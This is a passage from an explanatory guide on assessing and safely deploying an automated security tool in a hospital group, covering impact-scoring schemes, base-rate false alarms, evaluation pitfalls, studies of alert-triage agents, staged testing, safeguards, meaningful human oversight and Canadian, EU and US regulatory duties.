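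The answer on economic interests is much more informative. The department states that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that the worst case is a person entitled to a higher benefit whom the model classes as "no change". It does not estimate how many people this would happen to or how much money they would lose. The 90% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims with no change, or that 90% of the claims it classes as "no change" are classed correctly, in which case one closed claim in ten could be wrong.

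To protect claimants, the department planned for staff to make random manual checks and for officers to recalculate a claim if the person asks about it. But people who do not know that they are owed money have little reason to ask. Level I may still be right for most claimants. A reader can challenge the rating only because the department wrote down the worst case, which the score alone does not show.

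### When nobody knows the answer

The blank online form in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* starts at Level 1 with zero points, and the government instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A project's score therefore rises only as officials enter risks they know about.

Not knowing an answer can change the result. In the employment insurance form, which used an older version of the tool, the department received four points because the system drew on several data sources and another four because it connected to other IT systems. Kumar found teams uncertain about these kinds of facts. If those weights still apply, a project with 92 points (54.4%, Level III) would score 84 (49.7%, Level II) and face lighter requirements if the department knew neither answer.

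The rule is arguably reasonable at the start of a project, when many answers do not exist yet. If officials had to choose the highest option each time, a large share of early projects might be rated Level IV, and nobody could use the levels to decide where to concentrate.

The argument no longer works when the department completes the form again before launch. By then, an unknown answer about harm usually means nobody has investigated. An "unknown" that stayed visible would be more useful to a reviewer than a low score, which looks the same whether the department checked or guessed.

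New Zealand takes the opposite approach. Under Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide*, agencies first answer a few screening questions, and they complete the full questionnaire if they answer "Yes" or "Unsure" to any of them. In one of the guide's examples, software that turns handwriting into text is unlikely to matter much in an archive, but it could affect people's chances if an agency used it on application forms, because it might misread some applicants' writing. An official who did not know which documents the software would process would answer "Unsure" and have to find out.

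The hospital group already rates unanswered questions about harm as high risks. This takes extra time when the answer turns out to be harmless, but the delay matters much less than missing a serious harm. The group should keep the word "unknown" beside each such rating, because an executive may otherwise mistake a precautionary "high" for a measured one.

### Rating each right separately

A different method avoids the total. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is an ethics advice note for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research department issued it in May 2026, with a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Alessandro Mantelero, who holds a chair at the Polytechnic University of Turin, had earlier proposed the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

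Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, that assessors rate the risk to each affected right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the likelihood and gravity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the effort needed to repair it. Assessors do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights, so a very high risk to health stays very high however well the organisation protects personal data.

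The combined Catalan template uses the same four factors. Its tables lead the assessor through these steps:

1. Rate the probability of the harm and the exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned it could reach. Together they give the likelihood.
2. Rate the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it. Together they give the severity.
3. Combine likelihood and severity into an overall level for that right.
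4. Choose measures, then rate the right again to find the residual risk.

Mantelero's note also contains a warning for organisations that, like the hospital group, want to reuse their data protection assessment. Such an assessment should in principle consider other rights too, but Mantelero argues that in practice assessors pay them limited attention and justify their conclusions in data protection terms. The hospital can safely copy its list of data sources from one document to the other, but it should rate the harms afresh, because the risk of a late dose does not depend on whether the tool keeps its logs too long.

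The method does not prevent every kind of offsetting. The hospital tool could protect patients' health by stopping an attack and damage it by isolating a workstation. If the team gives health a single rating, one effect may cancel out the other. Rating each harm as well as each right avoids this. Only a handful of patients are in intensive care at any time, so a low exposure rating could also pull down the overall level for a harm that might kill one of them. To prevent this, the team can decide in advance that a small number of people never lowers the rating of a possible death.

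Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the Catalan Data Protection Authority released free software for its own version of the method on 7 October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect and enters four ratings for each. After the user adds safeguards, the program recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. The program is based on a model from a working group led by Mantelero, which the authority presented in January 2025 with four real cases. The authority says Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference later that year.

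The program runs entirely on the user's computer and makes no remote connections, which is an advantage for a hospital whose assessment lists the attacks its defences tend to miss. But the program cannot check whether the entries are true, and the authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If a team rates the probability of an intensive care lockout as "low" without evidence, the program will still produce a neat report based on that guess.

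### Comparability, false precision and offsetting

Canada's score has a strong advantage over the qualitative methods because every department answers the same questions under the same rules. An official cannot simply declare a favourite project low-risk, because the answers determine the level and the public can read them. With verbal ratings, one honest team may call a lockout "medium" while another calls the same lockout "very high". The score also gives a government with hundreds of systems a way to decide which ones need an expert's time.

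The scores are hard to compare across versions of the tool and across departments. An earlier version of the Government of Canada tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so 30 points then and 30 points now do not mean the same thing. Even under one version, two departments may interpret "little to no impact" differently, and the percentage would not show the difference. Kaye warns that misinterpreting such scores can create further risks. In the worked example, one mitigation point accounts for the whole difference between 47.8% and 56.2%, so these figures are less exact than they look.

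The more serious problem is that measures against one harm can offset the score for another. The mitigation score combines very different kinds of measures, and the 15% deduction applies to the whole raw score. A department can earn points for documenting data quality and removing names from records, and those points help reduce a total that includes harm to someone's health. For the hospital tool, encrypting the logs would protect staff privacy but would not help a patient whose nurse has lost access to the prescription screen.

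Verbal ratings also have weaknesses. A table that combines "medium" and "very high" into "high" still applies a formula, only with fewer steps. A list of eight separate ratings does not settle whether to go ahead, so somebody has to weigh a risk to patients against a benefit to patients without a total score. The need for that judgement is a reason to prefer such a list for decisions about deployment. Stats NZ states that completing the assessment does not make an algorithm's risk acceptable, and that the agency's decision-makers must take responsibility for deciding whether it is.

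A points system is a good way to sort many projects and decide how much scrutiny each should get, provided that a single severe harm can move a project to a higher level whatever its total. Separate ratings with written reasons are better for judging one system. The written details also matter to outsiders. Kaye reports that William Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the Canadian process, welcomed the publication of a supporting analysis for a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme. The document helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants, which they could not have learned from an impact level.

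The hospital group has only one tool to judge, so it should keep the five harms in separate rows and never add up their ratings. One person from security and one from clinical operations can rate each row independently before they compare answers. If one chooses "low" and the other "very high", they have probably imagined different wards or different times of night, and the assessment should record both ratings with the reasons. When the team later lists its safeguards, each one should lower only the rating of the harm it reduces.

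## Testing a security tool before it goes live

Testing lets the hospital group replace many of the guesses in its first likelihood ratings with counts. To interpret the counts, the team has to consider how rare real attacks are.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson used the same figures in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) to explain why intrusion detectors raise so many false alarms.

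The precision of a security tool follows from three numbers:

precision = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here *a* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate (the share of malicious events that the tool flags), and *f* is the false-positive rate. At the hospital, *a* is 20 in 2 million. The team assumes a detection rate of 95% rather than the vendor's 99%, because the vendor tested on office networks.

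| Per day | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 19 |
| False alerts | About 2,000 | About 20 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 49% |
| Analysts' time, at five minutes an alert | 168 hours | A little over 3 hours |

At the vendor's advertised false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the group would need 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day to read the alerts. If the tool acted on every alert, it would wrongly isolate devices or lock accounts more than 80 times an hour, and the hospital could not function. At 0.001%, one analyst could check every alert in a morning, but automatic action would still cut off a harmless device or account about 20 times a day. A tool accurate enough to advise an analyst may therefore be far too inaccurate to act alone.

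At the higher false-positive rate, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would increase precision only from 0.94% to 0.98%. Axelsson found the same pattern in a hypothetical small network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he doubted that detectors could reach that rate and still catch most intrusions.

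Axelsson's intrusion figures were assumptions, but later measurements support the argument. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed alerts from a working security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that only about 0.01% of that centre's daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

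The hospital calculation simplifies by treating every event separately. Twenty malicious events may all come from one intruder, so a tool that misses one event can still catch the intruder. Likewise, 50 false alerts may all concern one badly configured scanner. The team should therefore count incidents and affected devices as well as events.

Some security centres use this clustering to reduce their workload. They add up risk points for a device or user and raise an alert only when the total is high. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites a centre that reported an 80% drop in alerts. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many attacks the centre still caught, because missing attacks also reduces the number of alerts.

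### Why laboratory results mislead

A researcher can honestly report an excellent score for a tool that later performs badly. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers examined each paper and found at least three of the mistakes in every one. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the model had some access to information it would not have in practice.

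One such mistake is to ignore the dates of the training and test data. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two published methods for recognising malicious Android apps. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate. The methods scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test data both mixed apps from the whole period, and 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones. The mixed training data included close relatives of the malware in the test data. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that performance may not stay consistent even with retraining.

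The share of attacks in the test data can distort a score just as badly. In experiments by Pendlebury and colleagues, the second method scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. The training data and the chronological order were the same in both tests.

Labels are another weak point, because researchers often copy them from other security products. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of their source collection. Leaving these out gives cleaner labels, but Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, since a tool will have to classify them in use.

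The hospital would have a similar problem if it used its older software's alerts as the correct answers. The team would record a false alarm when the new tool found an intruder that the old software had missed, and a success when both missed an intruder.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners said most of their false positives were alarms that had correctly detected suspicious behaviour with a legitimate local explanation. The technician's scheduled backup at the hospital would be an example. A vendor might reasonably count that alert as correct, but the hospital should count it as false when estimating wrongful isolations, because the ward loses its workstation either way.

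Recorded attacks also cannot adapt to the tool, whereas a real intruder can learn what it detects and change tactics. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an opponent who knows the system and looks for its weaknesses. More than half of the papers they reviewed did not do this adequately.

Finally, a high score may only mean that the test was easy. Arp and colleagues re-examined Kitsune, an intrusion detector that uses a set of neural networks, on 119 minutes of traffic from a small network of PCs and smart devices. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 88% of the malicious traffic. A simple rule that flagged unusual numbers of packets detected 99.6%, because the simulated attack was so conspicuous. The hospital should therefore run its existing software and at least one simple rule on the same data as the new tool.

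### Recent studies of AI in security work

The older studies mostly cover programs that classify files or traffic. Since then, researchers have built language-model agents that can search logs, look up addresses and write a report on each alert. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI that screens alerts and found that only a small subset included evidence from real operations.

Some of the tests are very small. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an agent classified all six synthetic alerts correctly, while a set of fixed rules detected 75% of the attacks, missing one.

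*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity and gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

The researchers then read the agents' records to find out why. When a search returned nothing, the agents tended to take this as evidence that the alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Asking an agent to review its own work added more errors than it fixed. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors.

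In a new design, separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge the dispute. The design requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and it missed only 3.1% of the attacks. A small open-weight model performed almost as well in this design, which suggests that how a vendor organises an agent's work can matter more than the model's size.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 3.1%. First, the researchers developed the new design after studying failures on the same alerts, so it needs a test on fresh ones. Second, attacks made up 18% of those alerts, whereas only one alert in 10,000 was genuine in the centre that Yang and colleagues studied. The published results imply that the design wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If it had the same error rates in that centre, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be correct.

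*CT0* (2026) reports a failure on a larger scale. Its model ranked groups drawn from 1.59 million alerts, and there was enough analyst time to examine a quarter of the groups. The quarter selected by the model included 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks. Ranking by the number of alerts alone included 42.4%, and a random selection would have included about 25%.

Evidence from live work is rarer. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real cases. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases, but accepted its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. In 15 cases involving the same type of network connection, the agent labelled the case uncertain and the analysts closed it as harmless.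 The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such connections, which was not recorded in any database available to the agent.

These figures measure agreement, because nobody independently established the right answers. The analysts also chose which cases to give the agent. But the results are still relevant to automatic isolation. The agent could only read data, so a bad recommendation wasted a few moments of the analyst's time. If it had been able to act on its recommendations, it would have taken some actions that experienced staff considered unnecessary.

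People can also become worse at noticing an AI system's mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a study done for Microsoft, tested one of the company's own products with 167 outside analysts who sorted suspicious emails. Those who had the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mainly because it put the likely ones first. But analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it wrongly called harmless, compared with 17% in the group without the agent.

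Bono concludes that analysts should skip emails the agent considers harmless, since their review adds little. That makes sense if the agent misses very few attacks. Given this result, analysts in the hospital's tests should not see the tool's verdict before they decide whether an alert was correct.

### The hospital's test sequence

The group can start with tests that cannot affect anyone and give the tool power only as the results come in.

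| Step | What the group does | What it can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of local data | Runs the tool on stored records | False alarms on the hospital's own devices and shifts | How the tool copes with live traffic |
| Simulated attacks | Has authorised testers imitate intruders | Which kinds of attack the tool detects, and how quickly | How often real intruders will use each kind |
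| Shadow mode | Runs the tool on live data and blocks its actions | How many devices and accounts it would cut off | How staff would cope |
| Limited trial | Lets it act on a few low-risk devices | How long recovery takes, and what staff do meanwhile | What would happen on a busy ward |
| Staged release | Extends its powers to one group of devices at a time | Problems that appear only with certain equipment | Rare failures |

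For the replay, the team might use 60 days of records, training the tool on the first 30 and testing it on the rest. The team should keep harmless and malicious events in their real proportions, and include a weekend, a public holiday and a change of agency staff. The vendor must set the alert threshold before seeing the last 30 days. If the vendor adjusts the threshold afterwards, the team needs new data for a fair test.

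The simulated attacks should take place in a separate test environment, or at agreed times on equipment that no patient needs. Testers should vary the machines they use, or the tool may score well just by recognising the testers' laptop. Arp and colleagues found a similar mistake in a test of Android malware detectors. Most of the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising the store. Some of the hospital's testers should know how the tool works, and some should try to make it isolate harmless devices. The group should report results separately for each kind of attack and keep the details confidential.

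In shadow mode, the group should withdraw the tool's permission to control the network switches and staff accounts. A setting in the tool's own console is weaker protection, because an update could reset it. Each day, two analysts check a random sample of events, including some the tool did not flag, before they see its verdicts. Someone else must watch for alerts that look like a real intrusion and pass them to the normal incident team. The group should mark those events in the results, because the tool's output affected how they were handled.

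Shadow mode can overstate the number of isolations. A wrongly flagged workstation stays online and may trigger 40 more alerts in the next hour, whereas a real isolation would have prevented any alerts after the first. The team should count these alerts as one episode. It also has to use the analysts' actual rota to estimate how long each outage would have lasted.

The limited trial could begin with laptops in the billing office during the day, while an analyst is on site. The group can measure how long each device takes to restore and log calls to the help desk. It should also watch for changes in behaviour, such as clerks sharing a colleague's login to avoid being locked out. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) argues that tests of a model's immediate outputs miss such effects, and recommends combining them with field tests and long-term studies. To learn how a disconnection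 would affect wards, the group can disconnect a spare workstation in a planned exercise while the normal one stays available.

If the results are acceptable, the group extends the tool's powers in stages, perhaps to all office computers, then laboratories, then ordinary wards. It should set the conditions for each stage before seeing the results of the previous one.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software, and many Windows machines crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. Airlines cancelled flights, and some hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

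A faulty CrowdStrike update caused the outage, not an AI decision. The update contained detection rules that used 21 pieces of information, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had a fault of its own and approved the file. According to the company's later analysis, earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item.

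CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. Neither precaution applied to this kind of rule update, which went to customers' machines all at once. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike later introduced staged release for these updates and gave customers more control over them.

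The case shows why the hospital's staged release has to cover updates as well as the original installation. Under the proposed contract, urgent detection rules can arrive at once and the group can reverse them, but it cannot easily reverse a rule on a computer that no longer starts. A better arrangement would be to send each urgent rule to 50 office computers and wait an hour before sending it to the wards. The delay gives an intruder slightly more time, but a fault that crashes machines within minutes would affect 50 computers instead of thousands.

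### Unequal errors between groups of staff

In the earlier example, the tool wrongly cut off 9 of 900 permanent day staff and 10 of 100 agency nurses in a month. Before acting on such a difference, the team should check whether it could be due to chance.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the permanent staff, the range is about 0.5% to 1.9%, and for the agency nurses it is about 5.5% to 17.4%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the tool wrongly cut off 2 of 12 people who use assistive software, the range would be 5% to 45%, too wide for a firm conclusion. The team could learn more by inviting those employees to try their normal tasks in a test environment.

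The team should then look for the cause. Agency nurses may work more nights, so the team should compare them with permanent nurses on the same shifts. It should also calculate errors per person and per 1,000 logins, since someone who logs in on several wards has more chances to trigger an alert. Even if night work fully explains the difference, agency nurses still lose access more often, and the group has to deal with that.

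The team must also decide which kind of equality it wants. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the false-positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score indicated the same risk for each group.

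The hospital could face the same conflict. Suppose intruders have stolen 10 of 1,000 permanent staff accounts and 2 of 1,000 agency accounts. The tool catches all 12 and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate accounts in each group, or about 10 per group. The false-positive rates are equal, but half of the alerts about permanent staff are correct, compared with a sixth of those about agency staff. Making the precision equal would require different false-positive rates.

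For lockouts, the hospital should prioritize the false-positive rate, because it measures how often innocent people lose access. Precision matters more when a manager reads an alert and is deciding whether to suspect the person named in it. The team should set acceptable limits for both figures before the test and report both.

### From test results to likelihoods

A percentage without the count behind it can be misleading. If the tool detects 57 of 60 simulated attacks, the team should report "57 of 60, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 98%". That interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that real intruders behave differently from the testers.

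In the phishing study, Microsoft's agent identified every malicious email in the original set, but there were only 11. Bono reports that Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples were close to 80%.

To compare the tool with the older software, the team should run both on the same events and concentrate on those where they disagree. Tsegai and colleagues used this paired method for their agent designs. If the new tool catches 12 attacks that the old one misses, and misses 3 that the old one catches, those 15 cases are the evidence about which tool detects more.

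The assessment should also estimate the likelihood of harm, which detection figures alone do not provide. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) breaks expected loss into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. Each factor needs its own evidence. The wider method is an untested proposal by an independent researcher, but this breakdown is ordinary probability.

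Suppose that, in 90 days of shadow mode, the tool would have wrongly isolated an intensive care workstation 15 times. That is about 60 times a year, with a 95% range of roughly 34 to 100. Clinicians estimate that one in 200 of these outages would cause a serious injury, but say the figure could be from one in 1,000 to one in 50.

The central estimate is 0.3 serious injuries a year, or about one every three years, which is "medium" on the team's scale. Combining the two low figures gives about one injury every 29 years, which is "low". Combining the two high figures gives two a year, which is "high". Most of the uncertainty comes from the clinicians' estimate, so another month of shadow mode would add little. The group would learn more from exercises on the ward and from records of past computer failures.

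A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, the upper 95% confidence limit is about three divided by the length of the test. After 30 days without a wrong isolation in intensive care, the true rate could still be as high as one every 10 days. The team would need 90 days without a wrong isolation to support a claim of less than one a month, and three years to support a claim of less than one a year. The hospital cannot wait three years, and the vendor will have changed the tool many times by then. Intensive care therefore needs a safeguard that works even if the tool makes a mistake.

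## Choosing safeguards and deciding whether to deploy

In the shadow-mode example, the tool would have isolated an intensive care workstation about 60 times a year. Knowing this makes no one safer until the group changes something and makes a particular person responsible for keeping the change in place.

### From a finding to a safeguard

For each harm, the assessment should record a measure, an owner, evidence that the measure works, a limit on residual risk and an indicator to watch once the tool is in use. The hospital's entries for three harms might look like this:

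| Harm | Safeguard | Owner | Evidence that it works | Limit on residual risk | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool cuts off a device in intensive care | An exclusion list of life-supporting devices and intensive care workstations, for which the network switches refuse the tool's commands | Head of clinical engineering | Testers try to make the tool isolate a spare device of each listed type, and every attempt fails | Less than one serious injury in 20 years | Devices missing from the list |
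| The tool locks out a nurse whom it wrongly suspects | An analyst approves each lock; until then the tool can only block bulk copying of records | Head of security operations | Analysts reject at least 18 of 20 false requests planted among the real ones | Two wrongful locks a month per 1,000 staff, with agency nurses counted separately | Share of requests that analysts approve, and time spent on each |
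| An ordinary ward loses a workstation at night | The night site manager can reconnect it to the prescription system alone, without waiting for an analyst | Night operations manager | 20 unannounced drills, each finished within ten minutes | No ward waits longer than ten minutes | Time from isolation to reconnection |

The owner should be one post-holder with the authority to fix the measure. Clinical engineering owns the exclusion list because its staff know when a new ventilator arrives.

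The team can calculate the residual risk from the same figures it used for the original risk. Suppose the exclusion list omits 2% of the relevant devices. The tool could still isolate one of these about 1.2 times a year. If one outage in 200 causes a serious injury, the estimate is one injury in about 170 years. But the missing devices will probably be the newest, whose traffic is new to the tool. If it flags them ten times as often as the others, the estimate rises to one injury in 17 years, which is over the limit.

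The group should therefore reverse the list, so that it names the devices that clinical engineering has approved for the tool to isolate, and the tool leaves all others alone. An intruder can then hide on an unlisted machine. To limit that risk, the group can put clinical devices on a separate part of the network where they can reach only the systems they need.

Even if all 20 drills succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so the night operations manager has to keep running the drills after launch.

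### The order of preference

Safety engineers generally prefer measures that don't depend on anybody's attention. For the hospital tool, the order is:

1. Remove the hazard. The group buys a version that cannot isolate anything.
2. Limit the tool's powers. It may isolate office laptops but no clinical devices, and no more than three machines an hour at each site.
3. Add human checks. An analyst approves an action before it takes effect.
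4. Inform people. Ward staff learn what a lockout looks like and where to find the paper procedure.

The limit of three machines works even at 3 a.m. when nobody is watching. It also works if an attacker triggers 30 isolations at once, whereas an analyst would have 30 requests to judge. A briefing helps only if the nurse on duty attended it and remembers it.

But removing the hazard also removes the fast response the group wanted to buy. A sensible rule is to start at the top of the list, move down only when a measure would remove too much protection, and record how much protection it would have removed.

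The Executive Office of the President's minimum practices in M-25-21 come mostly from the lower half of this list. Agencies must train operators, provide suitable human oversight, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They must also make sure the AI has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable".

### When human approval fails

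At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the hospital tool would raise about 2,000 alerts a day. If the tool needed approval to act on each one, a single analyst on an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds per decision. An analyst who refused every request without reading it would be right 99% of the time, because that share of the alerts would be false, but would fail to stop any real intrusion.

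A more accurate tool encourages analysts to trust its verdicts too readily. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were more likely than those who did not to miss attacks that it had wrongly called harmless.

People can also fail to act on a correct warning. In 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that the company's detection software had raised alarms early in the attack, that staff had not acted on them, and that the security team had turned off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that requiring human approval is not always the cautious option.

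Sometimes approval would come too late to help. The hospital's on-call analyst lives 40 minutes away, and an intruder may reach other machines within the hour. Approving by phone would be faster, but someone who has just woken up and sees only a username and a risk score has little basis for saying no.

The law can encourage token human approval of automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with three exceptions. A ten-minute lockout is probably not significant enough, but a block that costs an agency nurse a week's pay might be. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom has since relaxed its version. Most such decisions are now lawful there by default if people are told about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention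 and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and critics argue that this wording is ambiguous and rewards token checks.

In its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (AP) tries to describe what a real human check requires. It refers to Article 14 of the AI Act, which treats human oversight as protection against the negative effects of algorithmic decisions. An approval step that never changes an outcome gives no such protection, so it does not count as oversight by that standard.

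At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the hospital tool raises about 39 alerts a day. If 12 of them are requests to lock an account, an analyst can spend ten minutes on each and finish in two hours. The analyst should see the evidence before the tool's verdict, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. The planted requests will show whether analysts are assessing each request or just approving it.

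The group also has to decide what happens when nobody answers the tool's request to lock an account. If the tool locks the account after a timeout, no human checks the decision at night, but if the request lapses, the intruder carries on. Blocking only bulk copying until someone answers protects the records while the nurse keeps access to her patients' prescriptions.

### Canada's duties by impact level

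In Canada, the impact level determines other requirements besides peer review. The table shows requirements from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive, along with the approval rule that the Government of Canada proposed in November 2024. A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
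|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Staff training (2023) | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate (2023) | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Approval to operate (2024 proposal) | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

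The directive changed on 24 June 2025, so a department should take the exact wording from the current version. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), a legal article that cites the amended text, confirms that a human must make the final decision only at levels III and IV, and that Appendix C still requires approval to operate.

The 2024 proposal would also require that staff be able to override the system at every level after launch, and that departments document overrides, complaints and unexpected effects and use them to correct problems. It dropped a separate duty in the 2023 text to plan for IT recovery and business continuity. The hospital should keep such plans whatever the directive requires, because its analysts will need a way to work if the tool goes down.

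Requiring more senior approval as the stakes rise is sensible, but both the approval and the human oversight then depend on the level a project is assigned. If a single mitigation point moves a project from level III to level II, it no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve it.

Mabkhout also criticises the directive for not addressing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output because it seems neutral and scientific. An official who accepts every recommendation could therefore satisfy the rule on final decisions without exercising any judgement.

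The rule suits decisions that can wait. An official can take a day to review a refused benefit, and the claimant loses little by the delay. If the rule also covered the hospital tool at level III, it would prohibit automatic isolation of even a billing laptop, and an intruder could take advantage of the delay.

### Notification in the European Union

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a deployer that has completed a fundamental rights impact assessment to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed questionnaire. An exemption exists for cases where an authority has allowed a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health.

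Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for the authority's reply, and it sets no level of risk at which deployment becomes unlawful. A deployer could report a serious residual risk and start using the system the same day. The authority can still investigate, but the system may already have harmed people by then.

Data protection law has a stronger check, which could apply to the hospital group even though its tool is not high-risk under the AI Act. If the data protection impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain after the group's safeguards, the group must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority can prohibit the processing. It has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and the group would have to include this time in its schedule.

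### Mandatory discontinuation and waivers in US agencies

M-25-21 has the plainest rule of the three regimes for stopping use. If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. The Executive Office of the President also directs agencies to have a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs badly, and to stop using it if they cannot properly mitigate the risk.

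The word "safely" is important for a security product because a federal hospital that abruptly switched off its only intrusion detector could leave patients worse off. The rule applies to the AI functionality rather than the whole product, so the hospital could remove the tool's power to isolate devices and return to its older software and its analysts. This is possible only if it has kept the older software working.

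An agency can avoid discontinuation if its chief AI officer waives the practice in question. The conditions are fairly strict:

- The officer must assess the risks of that particular system in its setting.
- The officer must conclude in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.
- The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.
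- The White House budget office receives the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days.
- The agency publishes a summary with its reasons, as far as law and government policy allow.

A federal hospital under attack might have good reason to waive public consultation on an emergency tool, but waiving the fail-safe would be much harder to justify, because a tool that can disconnect a ward is more dangerous without one.

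Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out. A month's trial on billing laptops would fit the limits on scale and duration, but an open-ended trial in every ward would be a deployment.

### Five possible decisions

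An assessment that can end only in approval gives the team little reason to look for problems. The hospital's executive should have at least five choices:

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The tests show every harm within its limit |
| Deploy with limits | The harms stay within their limits only for certain devices, users or hours |
| Run in shadow mode | Live data could settle an important question within a few months |
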